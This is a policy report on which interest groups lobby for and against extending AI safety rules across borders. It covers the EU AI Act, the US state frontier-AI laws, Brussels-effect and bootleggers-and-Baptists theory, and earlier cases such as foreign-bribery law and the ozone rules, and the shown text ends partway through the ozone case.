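# Which interest groups lobby for and against extending AI safety regulation across borders

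## How AI safety rules cross borders, and who has a stake

Companies sell the same AI models in dozens of countries, but the laws that govern those models come from individual states and the European Union. Since 2024 the EU, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI companies to examine and disclose the dangers of what they build, and each law also covers companies headquartered elsewhere. Businesses, trade bodies, unions, campaigners and foreign governments lobby to widen or narrow the laws' reach.

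An AI safety rule is a binding or agreed requirement that those who build or use AI assess, reduce, report or disclose its risks. This excludes digital taxes, competition law and copyright, though many of the same companies lobby on those too. An interest group is an organisation, or a set of organisations with a common stake, that tries to influence a public decision it has no authority to make. Single companies with a lobbyist count, as do foreign governments that petition or pressure another country's government.

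### Five routes across a border

AI safety rules cross borders most directly through extraterritorial scope, a law's claim to bind companies established outside the jurisdiction that made it. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. The law firm Cooley, in its client note *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, describes the Act as applying globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. American states write similar clauses. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers frontier models, the general-purpose models that require the most computation, if companies develop, deploy or operate them "in whole or in part" in the state. A developer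 in Paris or Hangzhou that serves users in Manhattan therefore falls under the New York law.

A rule can also spread because a company finds it simpler to follow one rule everywhere than to run separate versions of its product. When companies apply EU rules worldwide, scholars call it the de facto Brussels effect. When other states copy EU rules, they call it the de jure Brussels effect. The effect happens only under certain conditions, including a market too large for companies to abandon. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports, as evidence that the effect has begun for AI, a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of the firms that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47% have headquarters outside the EU.

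The 47% amounts to just under a hundred companies, about 3% of the sample, because only 13% of the companies have a formal AI governance framework and 53% of those cite the Act. The foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based". Article 2 binds any of these firms that sells AI in the EU, even if its headquarters are elsewhere, though Hajdari's article at one point suggests otherwise. Mentioning a law in a disclosure is also much easier than changing a product for customers outside the EU.

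Rules spread de jure when other jurisdictions copy them, and the clearest AI case so far is inside the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" appears in both the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's legislative findings. Governor Kathy Hochul had asked for changes to New York's original bill, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois then drew on both laws, Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing. A foreign parliament can copy a statute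 in the same way, though it has fewer reasons to keep the wording.

Under mutual recognition, compliance with one jurisdiction's rule counts as compliance with another's. In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced a bill of this kind, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). A developer with a suitable safety protocol could have satisfied it by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article behind the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The developer would then not have been liable for mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The frontier law that Illinois enacted that July, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, recognizes equivalent federal rules but no foreign ones.

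Governments can also agree on rules through treaties, technical standards or trade agreements. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed in September 2024, commits its parties to adopt measures to identify and reduce AI risks. The Illinois Act requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks, which gives standards drafted by international committees some weight in Illinois law. Trade agreements can extend a rule to other countries or limit what a partner may require of foreign companies.

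Each route gives lobbyists a different target. A company that dislikes the AI Act's extraterritorial scope can lobby the EU, or lobby its own government to complain to the EU. To stop other countries from copying the Act, it has to persuade each government that considers doing so. Worldwide compliance requires no lobbying, because the company itself decides whether to apply the Act's rules everywhere.

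### The rules in December 2026

EU law separates a regulation's entry into force from its application. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that "applicable" means enforceable by a regulator, while entry into force often only starts a transition period. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but much of it still does not apply.

The part of the EU AI Act that matters most to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already applies. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties, including technical documentation, since 2 August 2025. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out.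 The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines for model providers run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, the ceiling is 7% or €35 million.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is aimed at the most capable models. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and, unlike official EU standards, granting no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

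That regulation is the digital omnibus on AI, which changed the AI Act six days before a major deadline. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split it from a wider package on data and privacy law, which is still under negotiation, and fast-tracked it so the new dates would take effect in time. Under the legal text, the duties on high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Neither date depends on whether the technical standards are ready. Hajdari gives August 2026 as the start date, which was the original general date.

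Besides postponing some duties, the omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into sector law, and softened the duty to train staff. But it banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with conditions for systems not intended for that purpose. It also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day a company fails to comply. The omnibus gave manufacturers lighter or later duties, but put the biggest model and platform companies, most of them American, under a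 stronger supervisor.

California has the only frontier AI law in force in the United States. It took effect in January 2026 and, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028.

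The New York and Illinois statutes share a template. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model that evades control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, whereas a fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in revenue. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states does.

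Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states and everywhere else. This is a forecast, since two of the laws have not yet taken effect. Congress could also overturn that standard. No federal statute overrides state AI laws so far, but a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House accord that leading AI companies joined in September 2026 is a voluntary pledge, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

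| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: first bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| January 2026 | California's frontier law |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: Commission's power to fine model providers; transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: bans on non-consensual sexual imagery and child abuse material |
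| 1 January 2027 | New York's law; Illinois disclosure statements and whistleblower duties |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses (Annex III) |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois safety frameworks and audits |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk products (Annex I) |

### Who has a stake

The groups below overlap. Google trains frontier models, runs some of the largest platforms and designs its own chips, so a single rule can affect it in several ways.

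| Group | Examples | What a rule from abroad touches |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Testing, documentation and reporting for their own models |
| Large platforms | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | AI features in services with users worldwide |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD | Few direct duties; sales depend on customers' spending on computing |
| Start-ups and investors | Young AI companies, venture capital funds | Compliance costs, and the size thresholds that spare small firms |
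| Industrial users of AI | Manufacturers, banks, hospitals | High-risk duties on products, hiring and lending |
| Trade associations | Computer and Communications Industry Association, DigitalEurope | Costs to members, who may disagree with one another |
| Consumer and rights groups | Electronic Privacy Information Center, BEUC | Protection for people in countries with weaker law |
| Unions | AFL-CIO, European Trade Union Confederation | AI that hires, monitors or replaces workers |
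| AI risk campaigners | Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project | Severe harms that could spread from any country with a frontier developer |
| Foreign governments | The US government in Brussels, the EU in Washington | Exporters' costs, and control over companies on their own soil |

### What a group wants, what it says and what it gets

A group's interest is what it stands to gain or lose from a rule, whether or not it admits this. Its stated position is what it tells officials or the public in a submission, letter or interview. Even when the two match, that doesn't show why the group took the position. Suppose a developer had already accepted the EU's safety code and then backed the February Illinois bill. It might have done this because it thought the code made models safer, or because the bill offered protection from lawsuits for almost no extra work. Its public statement could have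 been the same in either case.

Conduct is what a group does at some disadvantage to itself, such as signing a code or withholding a product from a market. Because of that disadvantage, a group's conduct is usually better evidence of its position than a press release. Conduct can still mislead, since a company may withhold a product because it is late and blame the regulator.

Supporting a rule at home is also different from supporting its extension abroad. A company may accept its own state's law but object to a second regulator overseas. Another may fight a law at home, lose, and then want the same law applied to its foreign rivals. Governments also sometimes defend the reach of their own laws abroad while objecting to the reach of other countries' laws.

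Lobbyists could support the same federal AI safety rule for opposite reasons, some to extend strong requirements to all fifty states and others to stop states such as Illinois from going further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would bar states from adding new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November 2026, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed preserving stricter state laws.

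The hardest question to answer is whether lobbying affected the outcome. The omnibus delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months, so any company that had lobbied for a delay got one. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which would have been problems for legislators even if no company had lobbied. The recitals also mention consultations with stakeholders, so lobbying may well have helped. Showing that it did would require more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed after a meeting or a sentence in the law that came from a company's submission.

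## What economic theory predicts about who gains and who loses

Almost any public statement can be matched to some interest after the fact. If a developer endorses a foreign safety law, a sceptic can say that the law burdens its rivals, and if the developer opposes it, the sceptic can point to the cost of complying. One way to avoid this is to predict a company's position from its interests before looking up what it told legislators, so that the prediction can turn out wrong. Those interests depend on where the company sells, which of those places already make it comply, what the rule would cost it in the others, and whether its competitors would pay the same.

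The method works best for companies, because most of what they stand to gain or lose is money. It explains less about why people join a campaign against catastrophic risk. Even for companies, it shows only which policy would be profitable, and managers can misjudge that or care about something else.

### Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and restated its conditions more briefly in *Exporting Standards* (2014). She argues that companies apply a strict rule abroad when five conditions are met.

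The jurisdiction must have a market that exporters are unwilling to lose. This depends on how much each exporter sells there compared with elsewhere. An EU directive on recyclable car parts had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers made. The jurisdiction must also have regulators with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Finally, it must want strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard has usually met the weaker ones too and has no reason to change its products for a lax rule.

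The rule must also apply to something that cannot easily move, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers are the standard example because they will not leave the EU to avoid higher prices, so a seller must either meet EU rules or give up sales there. Capital is more elastic. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could book them outside the EU.

These four conditions let a jurisdiction govern what foreigners sell inside it. The rule spreads further only if the product is non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot sensibly sell one version in the strict market and another elsewhere. The obstacle may be legal, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It may be technical, as when a firm cannot separate European users' data from the rest, or economic, because one production line costs less than two. Without such an obstacle, a strict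 rule affects only the market that imposes it. For example, a multinational can give its French staff the holidays French law requires and give its other staff fewer.

Bradford adds that many companies would have preferred a laxer rule and adjust only because leaving the market would cost more. Once they have adjusted, exporters have a reason to ask their own government for the strict rule, because domestic competitors that do not export have not paid to comply. In theory, this is how a de facto Brussels effect becomes a de jure one.

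### What the conditions imply for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these ideas to the draft AI Act, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT and nearly two years before the EU adopted the act. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market and expected few large sellers to leave the EU market.

Much of their analysis concerns divisibility, which they assess by comparing the profits from selling one product everywhere with those from selling separate versions. A company that sells its EU-compliant product everywhere pays the running costs of compliance on every foreign sale, and it may lose foreign customers who like the product less. Keeping a second version avoids those costs, but the company has to build and maintain it, work out which customers should get it, and prepare separate paperwork for other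 regulators. The company will sell a single version if that leaves it more profit outside the EU.

The cost of a second version depends on how early in development it must diverge from the first, a split that Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. A company may need two models if a rule affects the training data or the training run, but it can split the product cheaply if the rule affects only what is added after training. Tesla, for instance, used a software update to cut back its driver-assistance functions only in Europe. A company can also add a line of text, shown only to European visitors, saying that its chatbot is a machine.

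The same test can be applied to the duties that frontier developers now have. If a company sells the same model in Brazil as in the EU, the testing it does for the European Commission covers both. Safety training changes the model itself, so confining it to one region would be expensive. Filters on a model's output are easier to switch on and off by location. A report of a serious incident goes only to the authority that can demand it. Voluntary worldwide compliance would therefore tend to spread testing but not incident reporting, so people outside the EU could get a safer model and still have no regulator who learns when it fails. This gives campaigners a reason to seek new laws even in countries where companies already follow EU practice.

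Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect particularly likely for medical devices and plausible for some hiring and work-allocation tools and some general-purpose models. They expected less of an effect for credit scoring and government systems, which suppliers already build country by country. Four years later, nobody can test most of these forecasts because the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Their forecast for general-purpose models depended partly on whether the final Act would cover those models, and it does.

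Siegmann and Anderljung also expected that if EU-like rules reached the United States, they would come through the states. They thought companies would oppose the state laws, then ask Congress for something similar. The states did move first, but New York and Illinois borrowed from California. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that two governments facing the same problem can write similar laws without copying each other.

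Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, calls Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast particularly confident, though they described their conclusions as tentative. Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the success of EU privacy law. Regulators understand AI's risks less well than they understood threats to privacy, and the market may not become concentrated in a few large companies, an outcome Siegmann and Anderljung had relied on. The politics have also changed, with the United States and the United Kingdom declining to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Crum expects regulators to watch one another and copy selectively, with the EU as one source among several.

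Crum also argues that companies have a reason to want rules. Buyers often cannot tell whether an AI system is safe, so public regulation can reassure them and raise demand. Siegmann and Anderljung make a similar argument about credence goods, whose quality customers cannot judge even after using them. When customers cannot judge quality, sellers compete on price, and careful sellers may leave the market. A careful company may therefore want a rule both to build trust and to impose costs on rivals.

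### A worked example

A small calculation shows when a company should want a strict rule extended. All the figures are invented for illustration.

An exporter already complies with a safety rule at home, where "home" means any market that requires compliance. The EU is therefore a home market for an American developer that sells there. The exporter also sells q units in a foreign country without the rule, where it can either comply at a cost of c per unit or make a separate non-compliant version for a lump sum V. Before the rule is extended, it pays the smaller of the two costs, min(V, cq).

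Then the foreign country adopts the rule. Every seller there must now spend c per unit, and the market price rises by a share r of that cost. The exporter's net cost becomes (1 − r)cq. If nobody buys more or less than before, it gains:

min(V, cq) − (1 − r)cq

Suppose a firm sells 10 million units in a foreign country, full compliance there costs €2 per unit, and higher prices recover 60% of that cost. The firm spends €20 million on compliance and recovers €12 million, leaving a net cost of €8 million. A local rival that sells the same number of units, but only in that country, paid nothing before the rules were extended and now also bears a net cost of €8 million.

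| Company | Sells abroad before the change | Cost before | Net cost after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter, V = €5 million | Non-compliant version | €5 million | €8 million | Loses €3 million |
| Exporter, V = €12 million | Non-compliant version | €12 million | €8 million | Gains €4 million |
| Exporter, V = €30 million | Compliant version | €20 million | €8 million | Gains €12 million |
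| Local rival | Non-compliant product | Nothing | €8 million | Loses €8 million |

The exporter gains from a law banning the less safe version abroad whenever V exceeds €8 million, but it chooses to sell the compliant version everywhere only when V reaches €20 million. Between those figures, it sells the less safe version abroad even though it would profit from a ban. A company may therefore sell a less safe product in another country without opposing regulation there.

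The result is sensitive to r. If prices rise by only 30% of the compliance cost, the threshold increases to €14 million, and the exporter with V at €12 million loses €2 million instead of gaining €4 million. If prices do not rise, no exporter gains. The value of r depends partly on whether customers can switch to a product that the rule does not cover, such as a model from an exempt developer.

At r = 0.6, customers also pay €1.20 more per unit, or €24 million in total across the two sellers. In return, they and everyone else get a lower risk of harm, a benefit the calculation does not include. Someone who thinks the risk is large can support the rule even knowing which company will profit from it.

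The example also leaves out fixed costs. Suppose compliance takes €4 million of legal and technical work however much a company sells. That is 40 cents a unit for a company selling 10 million units and €40 a unit for one selling 100,000. The exporter has already paid for most of this work, while a start-up abroad has not. Legislators can spare small firms with a size threshold, as New York and Illinois do with their revenue test. But an exempt firm has no new cost to pass on and can undercut the others, which lowers r. So a large exporter has reason to want the threshold set low enough to cover its competitors.

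The example also leaves out changes to the rules and lost sales, which would shrink everyone's gains if higher prices drove customers away. A company that follows EU rules worldwide by choice can stop if the EU tightens them. Once a foreign parliament has put the same rules into law, the company can no longer stop following them there, and a second authority may interpret them differently and impose its own fines. Even the exporter that stands to gain €12 million might therefore prefer that other countries not adopt the rules.

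For frontier developers, the compliance cost per additional user may be close to zero, since they test and document each model once, however many people use it. Both their gain and their loss from extending regulation across borders would then be small. In that case, their lobbying should depend on liability for harm, release delays, publication of commercially sensitive information, and the number of regulators with power over them, none of which the calculation includes.

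### Bootleggers, Baptists and trading up

An exporter that asked a foreign parliament to raise its rivals' costs would fail without an ally who had a better reason for the request. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

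Yandle's example is the law that closes bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain because their legal competitors are shut. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and those who profit can offer the resources politicians need to win elections.

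David Vogel's *Trading up* (1995), which includes a chapter on Baptists and bootleggers in the United States, describes how countries that sell into a large, strict market raise their own standards towards it. Critics of globalisation had expected them to cut standards to attract business. In the American case, known as the California effect, manufacturers adopt California's strict standards for everything they make. Bradford explains the politics behind the EU version in a similar way. Environmental and consumer groups want EU standards to cover more of the world, European companies want foreign competitors to bear the same costs, and the EU has most reason to act abroad when it can please both.

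In AI, campaigners who fear severe harm from a model built anywhere could supply the public argument for extending regulation, and a developer that already follows the EU's Code of Practice could supply the lobbyists. Opponents can form the same kind of pair. An investor who wants to spare young companies the cost may side with someone who sincerely believes that regulation will hand China the lead. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who had worked in several US administrations, finds that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically between administrations. A company may therefore talk about consumer safety to one government and national strength to another, even though its interest has not changed.

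The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is easy to misuse. A company's profit from a safety rule does not show whether the rule makes AI safer, just as the bootlegger's profit does not show whether Sunday drinking was harmful. Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It can be tested where the allies' interests differ. Bootleggers want the bars shut but do not want more police. Similarly, an AI developer may want its rivals to pay for testing but not want outside auditors in its own offices. If it supports the audits too, self-interest explains less of its support.

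Some groups can also act on their interests more easily than others. Siegmann and Anderljung treat lobbying as a coordination problem, which a few large companies solve more easily than many small ones. Coordinating is even harder for customers who each pay €1.20 more. Large developers will probably appear in lobbying records more often than the people who use their products, even where the users have more at stake in total.

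### One common rule or several

A company can want a rule extended to more jurisdictions and weakened at the same time. Suppose three jurisdictions have different rules, each costing a developer €4 million to meet, or €12 million in all. A weak common rule that costs €3 million would save the developer €9 million, and a strict one that costs €10 million would still save €2 million. These savings depend on the common rule replacing the others. If the weak rule only sets a minimum, the developer pays €3 million on top of the €12 million, unless its existing work already satisfies the new rule. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law raise the same issue of whether a common rule replaces existing rules or adds to them.

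Real rules overlap, so the savings are often smaller than that. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that one safety framework may meet much of what they require. A weaker federal law that replaced them would mainly spare developers Illinois's yearly audit and any requirements other states might add later.

Companies have long known that they gain when their own standard becomes the common one. Yandle cites London's weavers, who won a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to have London's dimensions.

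Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe the contest over AI rules as a repeated game between governments and companies. A government regulates conduct in its own territory. Each company then complies, leaves the market, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving the same customers. The government can accept this or extend its law to activity abroad, as the EU did with the AI Act.

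Companies can easily evade rules on digital products, which complicates Bradford's point about inelastic targets. A company can move a training run to another country even though its users stay where they are. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and displayed the results to Europeans. Rules that apply when a company sells or deploys a model are harder to escape than rules that apply where it trains one.

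Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold also consider how companies influence foreign governments. A company can share its gains from evasion with a country that keeps its rules light by bringing it jobs, investment and exports, which gives that country its own reason to resist stricter rules from abroad. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU members bore some of the costs. When many governments respond by extending their laws across borders, companies face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties. They have to study each law and adapt their products to it, and they may have to run regional versions of a service that works better as one. Large companies that depend on scale then have a reason to lobby for harmonised rules.

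The game can end with different local rules coexisting, governments agreeing on common ones, companies adopting the strictest rule everywhere, or the market breaking into separate national blocks. The outcome depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by not selling one product everywhere.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predict fragmentation in AI regulation with occasional cooperation, perhaps between the United States and Europe, and no Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected parts of the Act to spread. Both groups accept that scale pushes companies towards one rule, but they differ over whether governments will let the companies' preference decide. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think governments won't, because leadership in AI matters too much to national security. The evidence from different countries so far tends to support their forecast, though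 the three state laws within the United States have converged.

Fragmentation would hurt developers but might suit chipmakers, since a country that wants its own AI also needs its own computing capacity. Companies that buy AI have different interests from both. Jacobides, Gawer and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation*, urge governments to align AI's suppliers with its adopters, which suggests that the two don't already want the same rules. For example, developers and the hospitals or banks that put their models to risky uses would each prefer that the other test the models and carry the liability.

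### Five predictions

1. Among companies that already comply with a strict rule in a large market, those that would find a second version expensive should support the same rule elsewhere, and those that can split their product cheaply should oppose it. If support bears no relation to the cost of splitting, the worked example has missed what drives these companies.

2. Companies that sell only where no rule exists should oppose extension more strongly than exporters do, unless a size threshold exempts them. Large exporters should object to thresholds that spare their direct competitors. Start-ups that fight a law from which they are exempt would count against the prediction, unless they expect to outgrow the exemption soon.

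3. Large companies that sell in many places should support a common rule that replaces stricter ones and lose interest if it only sets a minimum. Campaign groups and unions should do the opposite. Alliances between them should hold while the argument is about which companies to cover, and break over outside audits and over stopping states or countries from going further. Representative Trahan's proposal to preserve stricter state laws offers a test, because developers that back the FRONTIER Act to avoid a patchwork should like it less with that change.

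4. Businesses that use AI should favour extending duties on the developers of general-purpose models and resist extending high-risk duties on their own hiring, lending or products. Developers should prefer the reverse. If both groups oppose every extension equally, a general dislike of regulation would explain their positions better than the division of costs.

5. Governments should promote their own rules abroad once their companies comply with them, and object to foreign rules that fall mainly on their exporters. Washington should therefore complain more about EU duties on frontier models, most of whose developers are American, than about duties on high-risk uses, which bind many European firms too. Countries with no frontier developer should be readier to copy the EU, unless they hope to attract one with lighter rules.

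## What companies did when earlier rules crossed borders

It is too early to test most of these predictions on AI, because many AI rules have yet to take effect. Laws on bribery, the environment and data protection began crossing borders much earlier, and their history shows what companies first asked for, what they asked for after they lost, and what regulators did once governments had agreed on a common rule.

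A comparative case study collects the same facts about a few such episodes and checks whether a suspected cause is present where the outcome occurred and absent where it did not. The cause must also come before the outcome. If American exporters had campaigned for an anti-bribery treaty before any American law banned foreign bribery, the cost of that law could not explain their campaign.

The method can't show how often companies behave in a given way, because scholars study the ozone treaty partly for its success, and companies that decided a treaty wasn't worth the trouble leave few documents. The cases resemble AI only in the companies' incentives. A refrigerant manufacturer may have faced the same problem as an AI developer in paying to comply with a rule that foreign rivals escaped.

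### Foreign bribery

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, passed after the Watergate scandal, made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. It also covered foreign companies with securities registered on American exchanges. Few other countries had such a ban. About half the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income, according to *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012).

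Gutterman treats bribery as a prisoner's dilemma. A company wins more contracts by bribing, whatever its rivals do, yet efficient companies would do better if nobody bribed. A ban that covers only one country's companies therefore puts them at a disadvantage, but a ban that covers everyone could help the efficient ones. American exporters could remove their disadvantage by getting the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act weakened or getting its rules extended to their foreign rivals.

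For about ten years, most American companies covered by the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act tried to weaken it. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) recounts a 1981 government survey in which more than 30% of respondents with foreign business said the bribery ban had caused American companies to lose sales. The claim came from companies that wanted the law changed, and Senator William Proxmire, who had originated the Act, replied that it had curbed bribery without harming exports. That November the Senate passed a bill that would have removed liability for payments that a company had "reason to know" would end up as bribes, and taken enforcement powers away from the financial markets regulator, but the bill stalled in the House. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and other business groups kept lobbying until 1988, when Congress made much smaller changes and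 called on the president to negotiate an agreement at the OECD.

By 1994 American companies strongly supported the OECD negotiations on bribery, and nearly all the groups that had fought the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act later lobbied for the OECD's anti-bribery convention. In 1981 an executive of Ingersoll-Rand, a machinery manufacturer, had asked Congress to let the president suspend the Act's bribery ban. In May 1998 Ingersoll-Rand was among 35 large companies whose chief executives urged the Senate to ratify the convention quickly.

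Gutterman and Brewster disagree about why the original campaign to repeal the law failed. Gutterman thinks Watergate had made repeal impossible to defend in public, since no member of Congress wanted an election opponent to call them pro-bribery. Brewster doubts that this was enough and argues that successive administrations kept the law tolerable by hardly enforcing it. The authorities brought only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996. When the campaign failed, most companies turned to the treaty.

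Some companies had a more positive reason. Brewster says General Electric, Boeing and Merck decided that doing business without bribes suited them. General Electric, which had itself settled charges under the Act, helped lead the lobbying for the treaty through the International Chamber of Commerce. These companies joined an existing effort. The Senate had called for international bribery rules in 1975, two years before the Act, and American officials had already sought them through the United Nations and trade talks.

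Companies' calls for an international agreement are also ambiguous. In the early 1980s, they argued against the Act partly because no such agreement existed, and in 1998 they used the same idea to argue for ratification. A company that says it wants a global rule may want to strengthen the home rule, or to suspend it until everyone else agrees.

The British, French and German governments resisted the treaty at first, fearing that their companies would lose arms and construction contracts. Corruption scandals at home, pressure from the campaign group Transparency International, and new economic research on the damage bribery does to poor countries made that position harder to maintain. The treaty opened for signature in December 1997.

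The treaty did not work as American companies had hoped. As late as 2014, well over half of its members had never prosecuted one of their own citizens or companies for foreign bribery. American prosecutors pursued foreign rivals instead. Complaints about competitiveness had helped produce a 1998 amendment that let the United States charge foreign companies for conduct with even a modest American connection, according to *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017). From 1997 to 2016 the authorities brought 428 cases. The ten largest penalties averaged $484 million, compared with less than $10 million in the earlier period, and foreign companies paid seven of the ten.

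Brewster credits the treaty with most of this change, because foreign governments stopped obstructing American cases and began to share evidence, though a 2002 law on corporate fraud also gave prosecutors new tools. American companies now competed on more equal terms, but the law had become far more dangerous to them, and the Chamber of Commerce went back to asking Congress to weaken it.

### Turtles, shrimp and import bans

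American companies could not shut a bribing competitor out of a contract in a third country. But when foreign companies sell in the American market, Congress can threaten to close that market to them. *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre 1995) examines 13 American laws that use import restrictions to push other countries towards conservation measures. Industry often fought environmentalists over the original standard, but once it was in force, the two sides worked together to extend it abroad. Foreign producers then had to bear the same costs or lose their American customers, either of which helped the domestic industry.

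In 1987 the US government required shrimp boats in certain waters to limit their trawling times or fit their nets with trap doors that let sea turtles escape. In 1989 Congress authorised a ban on shrimp from countries without comparable protection, according to *Might a Future Tuna Embargo Withstand a WTO Challenge*. A federal appeals court later found that the law's main purpose was to protect American shrimpers from foreign boats that avoided the cost, rather than to save turtles, according to WILDLEX's *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*.

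The State Department applied the ban only to the Caribbean and western Atlantic until environmental groups sued and won a 1995 ruling that it must apply worldwide. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 the WTO's appeal body ruled against the United States, but accepted that conservation conditions on imports could be lawful.

DeSombre extended the research in a 2000 book on endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries. According to Stevis's review of the book, *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, she found no case in which industry or environmentalists alone managed to start an attempt to extend regulation abroad. Whether other countries gave way depended mostly on American market power and a believable threat to use it. Policies with more international legitimacy did no better. The ozone rules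 were the greatest success, and the attempt to regulate tuna fishing in other countries' waters failed.

Stevis also cautions that DeSombre's cases were contentious, so they may understate how often countries adopt a rule because it benefits them. American experience, Stevis adds, may be a poor guide to weaker countries, which spend more effort adjusting to other countries' rules than exporting their own.

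### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont funded research and lobbied for delay, but American consumer companies dropped CFC aerosols and the federal government then banned most of them. European producers kept selling theirs. American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban, according to an estimate reported in *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

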